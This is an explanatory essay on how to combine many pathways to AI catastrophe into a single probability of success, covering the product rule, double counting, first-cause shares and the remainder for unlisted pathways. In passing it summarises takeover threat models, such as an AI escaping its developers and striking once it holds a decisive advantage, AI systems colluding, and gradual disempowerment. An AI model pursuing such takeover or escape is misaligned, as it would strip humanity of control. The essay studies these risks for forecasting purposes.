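# Conjunctive success and disjunctive failure: combining many sources of AI catastrophe into one estimate of success

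## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Some who think it very likely are concerned more by the number of dangers than by any single one. An AI system might pursue aims that its makers never intended. A government or a criminal group might use one to kill many people. Rival companies might rush to release systems that nobody can control. If any one of these would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a good outcome requires avoiding all of them, which may be unlikely even if each danger seems remote on its own.

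Success and failure are defined here so that exactly one of them occurs within a stated period. A pathway is a distinct route to failure that would be enough by itself. Failure is disjunctive (an "or" statement) because it requires only one of several conditions to hold, while success is conjunctive (an "and" statement) because it requires several conditions to hold together. The two descriptions are equivalent, since denying "A or B" is the same as asserting "not A and not B".

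Models of a disaster can also be disjunctive or conjunctive. The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a disjunctive model as one in which any of several conditions brings about the disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs all the conditions at once, so it is at most as probable as the least likely of them. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the usual example of a conjunctive model. Multiplying probabilities can therefore produce a high estimate of risk if success is assumed to need many things to go right, or a low one if catastrophe is assumed to need many things to go wrong.

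### The product rule

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). An event that can happen only once has no past cases to count, so its probability expresses a degree of confidence. Giving a pathway 10% means being as confident that it will occur as you would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

The calculation starts with the complement rule. Pathway 1 either happens or does not, so if its probability is p₁, the probability of avoiding it is 1 − p₁.

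The second idea is conditional probability, the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B once A has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Now let A₁ be the event of avoiding pathway 1, A₂ the event of avoiding pathway 2, and so on up to Aₙ. Success, S, is the case in which all of them happen. Applying the rule again and again gives

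S = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier ones)

This formula holds however the pathways are related, but it is hard to use because every factor after the first is a judgment about a world that has already avoided some of the dangers.

Independence removes the difficulty. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. If learning that the world has escaped any set of the other pathways never changes the chance of escaping this one, each conditional probability shrinks to the plain one, and the complement rule supplies its value:

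S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Under the product rule, three pathways to catastrophe with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 5% leave a probability of success of 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. The order of the factors makes no difference, and the result cannot exceed the smallest factor, here 70%.

Several modest risks can combine into a large one. If each pathway independently has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of success is 59% with five pathways, 35% with ten, and 12% with twenty. The table gives the chance of success for some other values.

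| Probability of each pathway | 5 pathways | 10 pathways | 20 pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Each new pathway with a 10% chance of catastrophe removes a tenth of the remaining chance of success. The first lowers it by ten percentage points and the twentieth by only a little over one, so the total never falls below zero. Subtracting ten points twenty times would give a negative number. For success to be more likely than not with twenty equally likely pathways, each must have a probability of catastrophe below about 3.4%.

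Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) report in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that people often overestimate the probability of a conjunction. In their first experiment, more experience with the single events made people's estimates correlate more strongly with the true values, but the estimates stayed too high. A common explanation is that people anchor on the probability of one step, say 90%, and adjust it down too little. Seven steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed only 48% of the time. These findings are a good reason to do the multiplication on paper, but they don't support the numbers being multiplied, and for AI nobody has objective values to compare those numbers with.

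### Soares's list

Nate Soares gave one of the fullest statements of the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published in July 2022. He headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across as wide a range of subjects as people can. Soares wrote that most of the possible outcomes are ruinous and that a lot of things need to go right for humanity to survive. He was answering readers who thought he believed that only a few outcomes were catastrophic and that humanity would somehow end up in one of them. He sorted the things that need to go right into three groups.

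The first group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be a way of deploying AGI that would prevent the world's destruction and that works with the fairly limited systems developers could realistically align early on. At least one leading organisation must know of such a strategy and accept it. At least one must also have time to work out how to build AGI and how to build a kind that can be aligned, and then to build, align and deploy it. Soares thinks this very likely means either that a single organisation is years ahead of the rest, or that every organisation capable of AGI is cautious and avoids putting much pressure on the others. Finally, no local or global authority may act erratically in a way that stops the organisation that would have saved the world.

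The second group concerns technical alignment, the work of giving an AI system the aims its developers intend. Some people must see this as their job, and their work must be central to how developers build AGI. They have to work productively and notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Unless they have a great deal of time, the problems must be ones where different people's work adds up or where little of the work has to be done in sequence. Much of the work also has to be done before there is any AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until the research is complete.

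The third group covers the organisations' internal dynamics. The first teams to have AGI must care about alignment in the right ways. Their bureaucracy must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, quite possibly amid serious technical disagreement and under immense social and time pressure. Staff must be able to detect warning signs, and those who detect them might need a lot of influence inside the organisation. The team must not leak the technology or split in a way that spreads it elsewhere. It must also keep the insights behind its lead secret, since a larger lead might give it three years instead of six months to work on alignment after reaching AGI.

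That makes about fifteen requirements, and Soares calls the list under each heading non-exhaustive. He puts the probability of ruin "in our lifetimes" at over 90%. In a footnote he rejects the common reading that he thinks ruin is unlikely and worth attention only because the harm would be so large. His estimate covers only misalignment. He left out misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, because he was fairly optimistic about how reasonable the relevant people would be once they had cleared all the other hurdles.

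Soares did not calculate his 90% figure by multiplication, and he gives no probability for any item. He calls the list a toy model and says that his real models are subtler and harder to put into words. The list assumes that there is an alignment problem to face under time pressure, but he mentions that fast, accurate emulation of human brains might arrive before AGI and provide a way around it. The chance of some such escape sets a minimum probability of success, however long the list grows, though he thinks this minimum is too low to change his 90% figure. He also says that some items trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor team dynamics or poor global coordination. An item is not a pathway in the strict sense if something else can make up for its absence. He accepts, too, that the items are correlated, so that the chance of survival is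 greater than the product of their separate probabilities.

He did not do this kind of arithmetic, but it shows that very different odds for the parts can give the same total. Fifteen independent requirements, each with an 86% chance of going right, give about a 10% chance of success, and so do three independent groups at 46% each. The total therefore doesn't show which odds for the parts are right. A reader who finds "over 90%" outlandish may find 86% per requirement rather generous, while a reader who gives each of the three groups a 70% chance of going right will put the chance of ruin at about 66%.

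A commenter under the name titotal raised a different objection, that the model depends on an early rogue AI succeeding in defeating humanity but never states this as a premise. The objection seems logically correct. Someone who is 95% sure that at least one requirement will fail, but gives only even odds that an AGI loose in the world could then win, should put ruin near 48%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to put the missing premise close to certainty. He argued that people's scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution, so deliberate engineering should be able to go far beyond it. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human study of the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called that a strong hint but not a proof. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) treats a closely related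 claim, that an AGI skilled in science and engineering can quickly outperform humans, as having "a disjunctive character", because several different advantages would each suffice. A conjunctive argument can therefore contain a disjunctive step, so calling the whole argument conjunctive or disjunctive is not very informative.

### An older quarrel over "and" and "or"

Writers on AI used this vocabulary well before 2022. In December 2008, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed picturing several specific possibilities instead of one in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He called the benefits mixed because being specific at all can bias the forecaster. By 2011, people at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, were describing the case for AI risk as disjunctive, and the claim met resistance on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI.

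The dispute was over the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and so advance rapidly. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes a draft in which Luke Muehlhauser compared it to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about by many routes. The post disagrees, using the example of a prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. One can present this as disjunctive, because she will buy something if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. One can also present it as conjunctive, because she must have money, she must need something, and the shop must be open. If the shop is closed, she will buy nothing, however many reasons she has to shop. The post argues that the many routes to disaster similarly all assume that AGI is possible and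 that explosive self-improvement will follow, so disaster can be no more probable than those assumptions.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a similar complaint that June. He thought the Institute's work would prove useful only if many questionable things were all true, though he conceded that anyone can rephrase any prediction to sound like an endless string of conditions. One commenter on the LessWrong post went further and called the title's question a false dichotomy, since any compound event can be written as an "or" of "ands" or as an "and" of "ors". Another pointed out that the post had not said which conditions an intelligence explosion requires, and so had shown only that the risk might be low. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, also sceptical, did set out numbered premises and called the case "strongly conjunctive", but it was assessing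 the claim that the Institute deserved donations, which requires more than the existence of a risk.

The commenter who spoke of a false dichotomy was right about the logic, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of taste. Given what one knows about Mary, there is a single probability that she visits the shop, and both descriptions must lead to it if every number in them is sound. If the two framings give different totals, someone has left out a condition or misjudged one.

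Kaj Sotala gave the disjunctive side its most systematic treatment. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) responds to the criticism that arguments for AI risk depend on a series of events that must all occur: the AI escapes, grows powerful enough to take over, and does so before anyone notices. Sotala replied that any one of several pathways could be sufficient, so blocking one is not enough. He extended the survey in a later chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. His summary of that chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018), gives two reasons for the approach. Focusing on a single story makes people miss the others, and it invites the fair criticism that the story contains many specific details, any of which might be false.

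His summary table has five headings: how great an advantage the AI gains, how capable it must be before it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it comes to act on its own, and whether there is one AI or several. Choosing one entry under each heading produces a scenario. In the "classic takeover", a single AI improves itself explosively, escapes, and strikes once it has a decisive advantage. In the "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over functions to many AIs because it benefits them, until people depend on systems that make all the decisions. Each scenario is a conjunction of five choices, and the catastrophe is a disjunction of the scenarios, the mixed form the LessWrong commenter had described. The table gives no probabilities. Many of its scenarios also differ in only one entry, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each, as if they were separate dangers,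 would count much the same event several times.

Turning a map like Sotala's or a list like Soares's into a probability of success requires answering four questions. What are the pathways, and is each one distinct and sufficient by itself to cause catastrophe? How likely is each one? How do they depend on each other, given that the product rule assumes they are independent? How much does the estimate change when the inputs change? With twenty independent pathways, lowering the probability of each from 10% to 5% triples the chance of success, from 12% to 36%, and few people could say with confidence which input is closer to the truth.

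## Defining success and listing the pathways without counting one twice

A pathway has to be enough by itself to cause failure, so anyone making an estimate has to define failure before listing the pathways. For example, an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a pathway to a global catastrophe but not, on its own, to extinction. The estimator has to choose an endpoint, an end date, and what to take for granted.

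### The outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be numerous and prosperous. If the estimate covers all three, any one of them counts as failure, and success means avoiding them all.

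Each endpoint needs its own argument. An argument for extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors of a disaster that destroyed every global institution, since people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An argument for irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, through many individually reasonable decisions to delegate to AI, provided that people also lost the means of reversing them. A broader endpoint includes more pathways, so it can only lower the chance of success.

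The endpoints are not pathways, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. The endpoints overlap, since an extinct humanity has also lost its influence over the future. Suppose loss of influence in this broad sense has a probability of 15%, and extinction accounts for 5 of those 15 percentage points. The chance of avoiding both is then 85%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.85 gives about 81%, which is too low because it counts extinction twice.

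Some outcomes are hard to classify as success or failure. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people, so it is unclear whether a permanent dictatorship run by humans would count as disempowerment. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Whoever makes the estimate has to decide whether such a regime counts as failure, because the choice adds or removes a pathway.

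Many writers use a less severe endpoint. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) deliberately leaves "major global catastrophe" almost undefined. That is reasonable in a paper about a model's structure, but a probability from the model would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

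Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of reaching an existential endpoint into two parts. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that the world then reaches one of the three endpoints. The second is the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance that the world then reaches an endpoint, and a 5% chance of reaching one without a catastrophe, the total is 2% plus 5%, or 7%. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* similarly rates how likely each misuse scenario is and, separately, how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe if it happened.

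The end date matters because risk accumulates over the years and because some pathways are slow. A terrorist attack could happen in any year, while a gradual handover of authority to machines might take decades. Nobody alive on the end date could observe that a loss will last forever, so one solution is to date the failure to the moment when the last realistic chance of recovery disappears. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an assessment which only measures whether the world has recovered by some date should report that and not call the loss irreversible.

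An estimate may also be conditional on certain events, most often that somebody builds AGI. The table gives the chance of success according to an imaginary forecaster who puts an 80% probability on AGI by 2100 and believes that AI can cause failure only if AGI arrives.

| What counts as failure | By 2040 | By 2100 | By 2100, given AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 98% | 94% | 92.5% |
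| Any of the three endpoints | 95% | 80% | 75% |

The forecaster could truthfully report a risk of 2% or 25% from the same set of beliefs. Much apparent disagreement about AI risk could arise in this way. AGI may also not be the only dangerous kind of AI. Sotala discusses dangerous capabilities that could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and superintelligence, and a determined group might be able to cause a catastrophe with a program that only designed viruses. If failure has a 2% probability even without AGI, the total risk by 2100 becomes 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 2%, or 20.4%.

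All the factors in one multiplication must share the same endpoint, date and assumptions. Suppose one source gives a 10% chance of a catastrophic bioterror attack by 2035, and another gives a 30% chance of AI takeover given AGI at any date. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.70 gives 63%, but that is not the probability of any clearly defined outcome. The estimate should also say whether it allows for the precautions people are likely to take. A figure that assumes no further precautions is not a forecast, but it can help show what those precautions might achieve.

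### How existing lists divide the dangers

Published lists of AI dangers are a natural place to look for pathways. Most were written to explain the dangers or organise efforts against them, and their headings seldom work as factors to multiply together.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of risk into four categories by proximate cause. Malicious use is intentional harm that people cause with AI, for example by engineering a pathogen. The AI race is a structural cause, because competition pushes countries or companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational risks are accidents at the organisations that develop and deploy AI, including leaks and thefts. The risk from rogue AIs, which people can no longer control, comes from the AI itself.

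Their examples show that the four sources overlap. In one, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone malicious obtains and uses it. This single disaster fits under three of the four headings, so a person who included it in each heading's probability and then applied the product rule would count it three times. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that some of the catastrophes they outline are mutually incompatible. Incompatible pathways can't be independent, because if one happens the other's probability drops to zero, and their probabilities add. If two incompatible pathways each have a 20% probability, the chance of success is 60%, whereas the product rule would give 64%.

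Grey and Segerie deal with the first of these problems by taking races and accidents off the list of causes. They have three categories: misuse, misalignment, and systemic risks, which emerge from how AI becomes part of society and which no single actor intends. They treat competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination as "risk amplifiers" that make every category more likely and more severe. This is much closer to what an estimate needs, because a race does the relevant kind of damage only if it leads to something on the list. They acknowledge that their categories still overlap. For instance, misuse can produce misalignment if somebody corrupts a system's training.

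Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, proposed a more political list in July 2026 in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. His families of bad scenarios are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few humans, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He says these families can overlap. Some are defined by how the harm comes about (misuse and misalignment) and others by who ends up in charge (concentration of power and the geopolitical shift), so a group that seizes a country using AI-run cyberattacks would belong to two families.

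Barak's endpoint is also much broader than extinction. He asks how the transition to AGI might have gone very badly for the United States or for humanity within the next decade or so. A world in which China is the dominant power counts as a failure for him, but in itself it would not meet any of the three definitions above. Somebody estimating the chance of avoiding extinction therefore can't use his five families as five pathways, because only the versions of the geopolitical family that end in extinction would count.

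*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) aims to classify harms exhaustively. It adapts the fault tree from safety engineering, where analysts start from the event they want to avoid and branch on conditions until every possible case has a place. The tree divides harms into six types by accountability. The first, diffusion of responsibility, covers cases in which no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. Where there is such a group, the harm may come from a system that its creators did not expect to have a major impact, from one they expected to be important but not dangerous, or from one whose dangers they foresaw and accepted. The last two types cover harm that the creators intended, with one for criminals and one for states.

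Each harm goes to exactly one of the six types, so nothing is counted twice and the six probabilities can be added. But the types are awkward to judge. An AI system that escapes control belongs to a different type depending on what its makers had expected, so one technical danger is spread over three types. Critch and Russell concede that an exhaustive list isn't necessarily useful, and note that sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. Their endpoint, "societal-scale harm", includes pollution and injustice as well as the end of humanity, so an estimate of existential risk would need only a fraction of each type.

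Sotala's scenarios are the opposite case. Each combines one choice from each of several headings, so the number of scenarios grows quickly. Five headings with three entries each would produce 243 scenarios. Treating these as independent pathways, each with a probability of only 1%, would put the chance of success at 9%. Entries under a single heading can also overlap. Sotala describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI might gradually accumulate a great deal of power and then find a way to become far more powerful.

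*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the longest list. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries taken from 74 existing frameworks. One classification sorts them by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Another sorts them by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

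The database is useful for checking whether an estimate has left something out, but it is not a list of independent pathways. It collects what 74 sets of authors wrote, so the same danger appears many times in different words. Most entries, such as unfair hiring decisions or leaks of personal data, are nowhere near enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The domains also overlap. For example, the subdomain for AI with dangerous capabilities includes harm caused by malicious people or misaligned systems, both of which have subdomains of their own. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Treating every entry as an independent pathway with a probability of one in a thousand would give an 18% chance of success, almost entirely because the list is so long.

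### Tests for double counting

Three checks catch most duplicates, though none of them works mechanically.

One way to check whether two entries describe the same pathway is to ask whether a single fix would remove both. Suppose a list contains "terrorists steal an AI model and design a pathogen" and "terrorists use a freely available model to design a pathogen". Strong defences against new pathogens would stop both, which suggests that they are variants of one pathway. Better security at AI companies would stop only the theft, so both variants should be considered when judging the pathway's probability, but they should not be separate factors. The fix has to be narrow, because one as broad as shutting down every computer would remove distinct pathways too.

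Fixes for some of the dangers on Barak's list could make others worse. Restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might reduce misuse, but it could also help a small group concentrate power. Two dangers that respond in opposite ways to the same measure are distinct. They may still depend on each other, and an estimate that assumes strict controls when judging misuse has to assume them when judging concentration of power too.

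People often call risks independent when they have shown only that the risks are distinct, which is a weaker claim. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) holds that there are "multiple credible independent catastrophic risks from AI". Its main reason is that solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove the other risks, since whoever controlled an aligned AGI could misuse it to dominate the world. That is a good reason to list misalignment and misuse separately. But a race between countries could make both more likely, in which case they are not independent in the sense the product rule requires.

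Another check is to rule out each of two entries in turn and see whether the other is still possible. If nobody ever misuses AI, bioterrorism with AI cannot happen, but other kinds of misuse are still possible without bioterrorism. Bioterrorism is therefore a part of misuse, and the two should not both be on the list. The same check applies to an AI race, which cannot cause failure if war, misuse, loss of control and every other way it could end in disaster are ruled out. A race therefore belongs among the conditions that change the probabilities of several pathways, rather than on the list itself.

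*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four illustrative classes of catastrophic risk. Two of them, disruption of critical infrastructure (such as transport) and attacks on energy systems, are harder to separate. Either could happen without the other, so they qualify as separate pathways. But a long failure of the power grid would also stop much of the transport system, and the same defences against intrusion might protect both. For an existential estimate, it is probably better to list the collapse of essential services once and treat the point of attack as a variant.

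The third check is whether splitting an entry into parts leaves the total unchanged. It should, because describing a danger in more detail doesn't make it more likely. For example, a pathway with a probability of 20% contributes a factor of 0.80. If someone replaces it with three ways it could happen and gives each the original 20%, the factor becomes 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.51. If the rest of the list contributes a factor of 0.855, the chance of success falls from 68% to 44%.

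When a pathway with a 20% probability is split, the correct figures for the parts depend on how they are related. If there are two equal, independent parts, the chance of avoiding each must be the square root of 0.80, or about 0.894, so each has a probability of about 10.6%. Three equal, independent parts would have about 7.2% each. If there are two equal parts that cannot both happen, each has 10% and the probabilities add. The difference between 10% and 10.6% is trivial next to the uncertainty in any such number, but giving each part the full 20% is an error that matters. Splitting a list also shifts people's judgements, even if they intend to keep the total fixed.

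The same error can make a catastrophe look too unlikely. A sceptic may argue that a dangerous AI must escape its developers, avoid detection, and get out of reach before anyone switches it off, then give each step a probability of 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. If the three steps are mostly descriptions of the same hurdle, the combined probability is not far below 50%, and 12.5% is much too low.

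Applying the checks to the lists above might give something like the following list. A pathway counts only when it leads to one of the three endpoints.

| Pathway | Variants to keep inside it |
|---|---|
| People use AI to kill on a vast scale | Engineered pathogens; attacks on essential services |
| AI systems take control against human wishes | One system strikes suddenly; several systems collude |
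| A small group uses AI to seize power permanently | A coup; a slow slide into authoritarian rule |
| AI leads to a war that states would otherwise have avoided | A first strike to keep a lead; automated escalation |
| People hand over control until they can't take it back | Dependence on automated companies; delegation by governments |
| Remainder | Whatever nobody has thought of |

The boundary between a takeover and a handover is the hardest to draw. In a story by Critch and Russell, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. They eventually deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Perfect obedience by each system to its owner would prevent a takeover, but competition could still drive every owner towards this result, which is a reason to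 list the two pathways separately. Someone who thinks obedient systems would warn their owners in time could reasonably merge them.

### Futures in which two pathways both occur

Even with a clean list, more than one thing can go wrong in the same future. This report therefore uses a convention, the first-cause rule, which assigns each failed future to the pathway that first became sufficient for failure, meaning that failure would have followed even if no other pathway had opened. Events that only raised the odds are contributing conditions, however early they came. In the story of the leaked system, the race came first and the leak came next, but neither would have caused a catastrophe unless somebody had used the system, so that future is classified as misuse.

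The rule needs an exception for events that are dangerous only together. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* entry describes existential risks that arise from two or more distinct events. Its illustration is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been rerouted after a terrorist attack at another airport, and the resulting congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack alone would not have destroyed either plane. When two events would cause a catastrophe together but neither would alone, the combination is a single pathway, and its probability is the chance that both happen. Another of the entry's examples, climate change that increased international tension and so triggered an AI race, would not need this treatment if the race then led to an AI takeover, because the takeover would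 be sufficient by itself.

The rule changes what the probabilities mean, and so how to combine them. Suppose two independent pathways have stand-alone probabilities of 30% and 20%, meaning the chance that each would cause failure if nothing else caused it first. The product rule gives a success rate of 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, and a failure rate of 44%. In 6% of futures, each pathway would be enough to cause failure on its own. If each comes first in half of those, the first-cause shares are 27% and 17%, which add up to the same 44%.

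Stand-alone probabilities can be combined with the product rule if the pathways are independent, whereas first-cause shares are added. Adding the stand-alone figures gives 50% success, which is too low because it subtracts the shared futures twice. Multiplying with the first-cause shares gives 0.73 × 0.83, or 61%, which is too high because the shares already correct for the overlap and multiplying corrects for it again. An expert's probability that misuse "will be the cause" of a catastrophe is a first-cause share, so it belongs in a sum.

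First-cause shares can understate the danger of slow pathways. If the 30% pathway in the example always strikes first, its share includes every future in which both pathways would have caused failure, and the slower one is left with a share of 14%. Eliminating the fast pathway would raise the slow one's share to its full 20%. Total failure would then fall from 44% to 20%, a drop of 24 points, although the fast pathway had a share of 30%. This matters most to people deciding what to prevent, who should also look at the stand-alone figures.

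### The remainder

A list of pathways includes only those its authors thought of. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered only 8 of their 24 subdomains. Many of the subdomains could hardly lead to an existential catastrophe, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the danger is missing. But only 7% of the frameworks covered the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, such as the one in the story of the automated companies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their examples of malicious use are only those they can foresee, and that AI might help to create dangerous technologies nobody can imagine now.

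The remainder is the probability set aside for pathways that nobody has listed. Leaving it out sets it to zero, which treats the list as certainly complete. An exhaustive classification has the same problem. Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge against gaps in their other five types, and their tree has a place for a disaster that nobody has imagined, but a person filling in the probabilities will still tend to think of the stories they know.

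The probability of undescribed pathways is hard to judge, but the fraction of the total probability of failure that the list covers, c, is somewhat easier to judge. If the first-cause shares of the listed pathways add up to L, the total probability of failure is L ÷ c. The table shows this total for different values of c when L is 20%.

| Fraction of failures covered by the list | Total chance of failure | Remainder | Extra factor for the product rule |
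|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 90% | 22% | 2 points | 0.97 |
| 80% | 25% | 5 points | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40% | 20 points | 0.75 |

The last column gives the extra factor for someone who has used the product rule to get a chance of success, here 80%, and wants to include the remainder. The method can also reveal contradictions. If someone's listed pathways come to 60% and they believe the list covers only half of all failures, the total chance of failure would be 120%, so at least one of those beliefs must be wrong.

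The fraction c is still a judgement, but two kinds of comparison can help estimate it. Two people can write their lists separately and compare them. If a quarter of the probability on one list belongs to pathways absent from the other, the second list probably covers no more than about three-quarters. It may cover less, since both people can have missed the same things, particularly if they have read the same books. One can also estimate how much of today's listed probability a list from several years ago would have covered.

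Barak's "hot mess" category suggests a very large remainder. He describes it as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", and guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the outcome will fall in this category. Taken literally, that puts more than half of all failures outside his other families, so if those families came to 10%, the total would exceed 20%. He compares the category to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses sour public opinion, a terrorist attack using AI leads the US government to restrict new models, American and Chinese development becomes secret, and one side strikes first because it fears losing a temporary lead.

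That story contains only familiar dangers in an unfamiliar order. Under the first-cause rule it would count as war, and a careful estimate of the chance of war would already include it. Only the "none of the above" half of the hot mess is strictly a remainder, so the figure to set aside should be smaller than Barak's guess implies. His loose endpoint is another reason for a smaller figure, because an accumulation of moderate harms could easily make a decade go very badly for one country but could much less easily kill everyone. He also gives no numbers, and he expects things to go well, more likely than not.

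The total should not rise automatically whenever somebody thinks of a new pathway, or enough brainstorming would make catastrophe look certain. *Dark Speculation* argues that methodical speculation about possible catastrophes is essential to evaluating AI risk, because the size and spread of the losses are unknown even for the classes of disaster already named. If such work turns up a new pathway with a probability of 2%, that probability was presumably already in the remainder for unlisted pathways, which should shrink by the same amount. The total should change only if the discovery shows that the remainder was too small or too large.

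Success can also come by unlisted routes, such as the brain emulation that Soares mentioned. A list of conditions for success must therefore allow for success without them, just as a sceptic's list of conditions for disaster must allow for disasters that happen without one of those conditions being met.

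## Deciding which conditions must all hold and which are each enough

A pathway to failure usually has several steps, and whoever makes the estimate has to decide how they fit together. Engineers who map accidents use two symbols for this. An AND gate marks an event that happens only if all of its inputs happen, and an OR gate marks one that happens if any of them does. Many disasters need both. The EA Forum entry on risk models gives the example of a disaster D that occurs if C₁ and C₂ are both true, or if C₃ is true:

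D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃

Suppose C₁ is that someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen that could kill everyone, C₂ is that the world's defences are too weak to stop such a pathogen, and C₃ is that AI systems take control against human wishes. Neither C₁ nor C₂ causes failure without the other, so they belong under an AND gate. C₃ is enough by itself. If the three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, the probability of failure through the pathogen route is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, and the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90, or about 15%.

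The same three numbers give very different answers with different gates. Someone who thought all three conditions had to hold would multiply them and get 0.6%. Someone who thought each was enough on its own would get 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 50%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than eighty, even though they agree on how likely each condition is.

The gates swap places when the same model describes success. The world avoids D if C₃ does not happen and at least one of C₁ and C₂ does not happen either:

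S = (not C₁ or not C₂) and not C₃

This gives 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85%, as it must. Rewriting a model adds no information, but it can expose a mistake. For example, if someone has put weak defences under an OR gate, success in the rewritten model will require strong defences even if nobody makes a pathogen.

### Why the label proves nothing

The LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone can write the same event with either an "and" or an "or", so calling AI catastrophe disjunctive gives no information about how likely it is.

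The number of parts doesn't determine how likely catastrophe is either. If catastrophe needs ten things to go wrong, and each has a 99% chance of going wrong once the earlier ones have, its probability is about 90%. If any one of ten independent pathways is enough to cause it, and each has a probability of 0.1%, its probability is only about 1%. "It needs many things to go wrong, so it's unlikely" and "it can happen in many ways, so it's likely" are both rules of thumb that depend on the individual probabilities being typical.

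Anyone who relies on an OR gate therefore has to show that each input is plausible and that each would be enough to cause catastrophe if everything else went well. People who think catastrophe is the default sometimes skip the second part. They list unsolved problems, such as specifying good aims for an AI system, making sure that it learns those aims, preventing misuse, and coordinating many developers, and conclude that the world is in great danger until someone has solved them all. But an unsolved problem may not be enough to cause catastrophe by itself. Misuse probably is, since a perfectly obedient system could still serve a mass murderer. Poor coordination is more doubtful, because it would be much less dangerous if every developer had a cheap and reliable way to align its systems.

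A sceptic who relies on an AND gate must likewise show that catastrophe could not happen if any of the conditions were absent. Both sides also need to say whether they are describing one AGI project or a long series of them. Several things may have to go wrong before a single project causes a catastrophe, but a long series gives that combination many chances to occur.

### Carlsmith's six premises

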